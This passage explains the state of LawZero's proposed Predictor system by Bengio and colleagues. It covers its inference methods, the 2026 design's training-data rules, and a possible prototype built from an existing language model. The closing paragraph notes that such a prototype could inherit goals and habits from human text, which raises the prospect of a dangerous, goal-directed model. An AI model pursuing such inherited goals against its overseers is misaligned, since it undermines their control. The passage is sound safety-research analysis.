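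But the probabilities in this formula come from the language model. Even with no amortization gap, the samples would follow the distribution those probabilities define, which can be far from P_n.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried these inference methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to generate. The 2026 paper specifies requirements for the dataset but doesn't give a finished algorithm for producing it. None of the three papers on LawZero's *Research* page reports a trained Predictor, although the list is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 paper. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* also says that researchers are still building the system.

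The quickest way to build a prototype would be to start from an existing language model, as the 2025 short-term plan does. The 2026 design rules this out for the actual Predictor, because it allows training only on data that separate facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues still think such a prototype could provide evidence about accuracy and safety relative to other systems. The prototype would start with whatever goals and habits the language model had learned from human text, so the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare before training would not apply to it.
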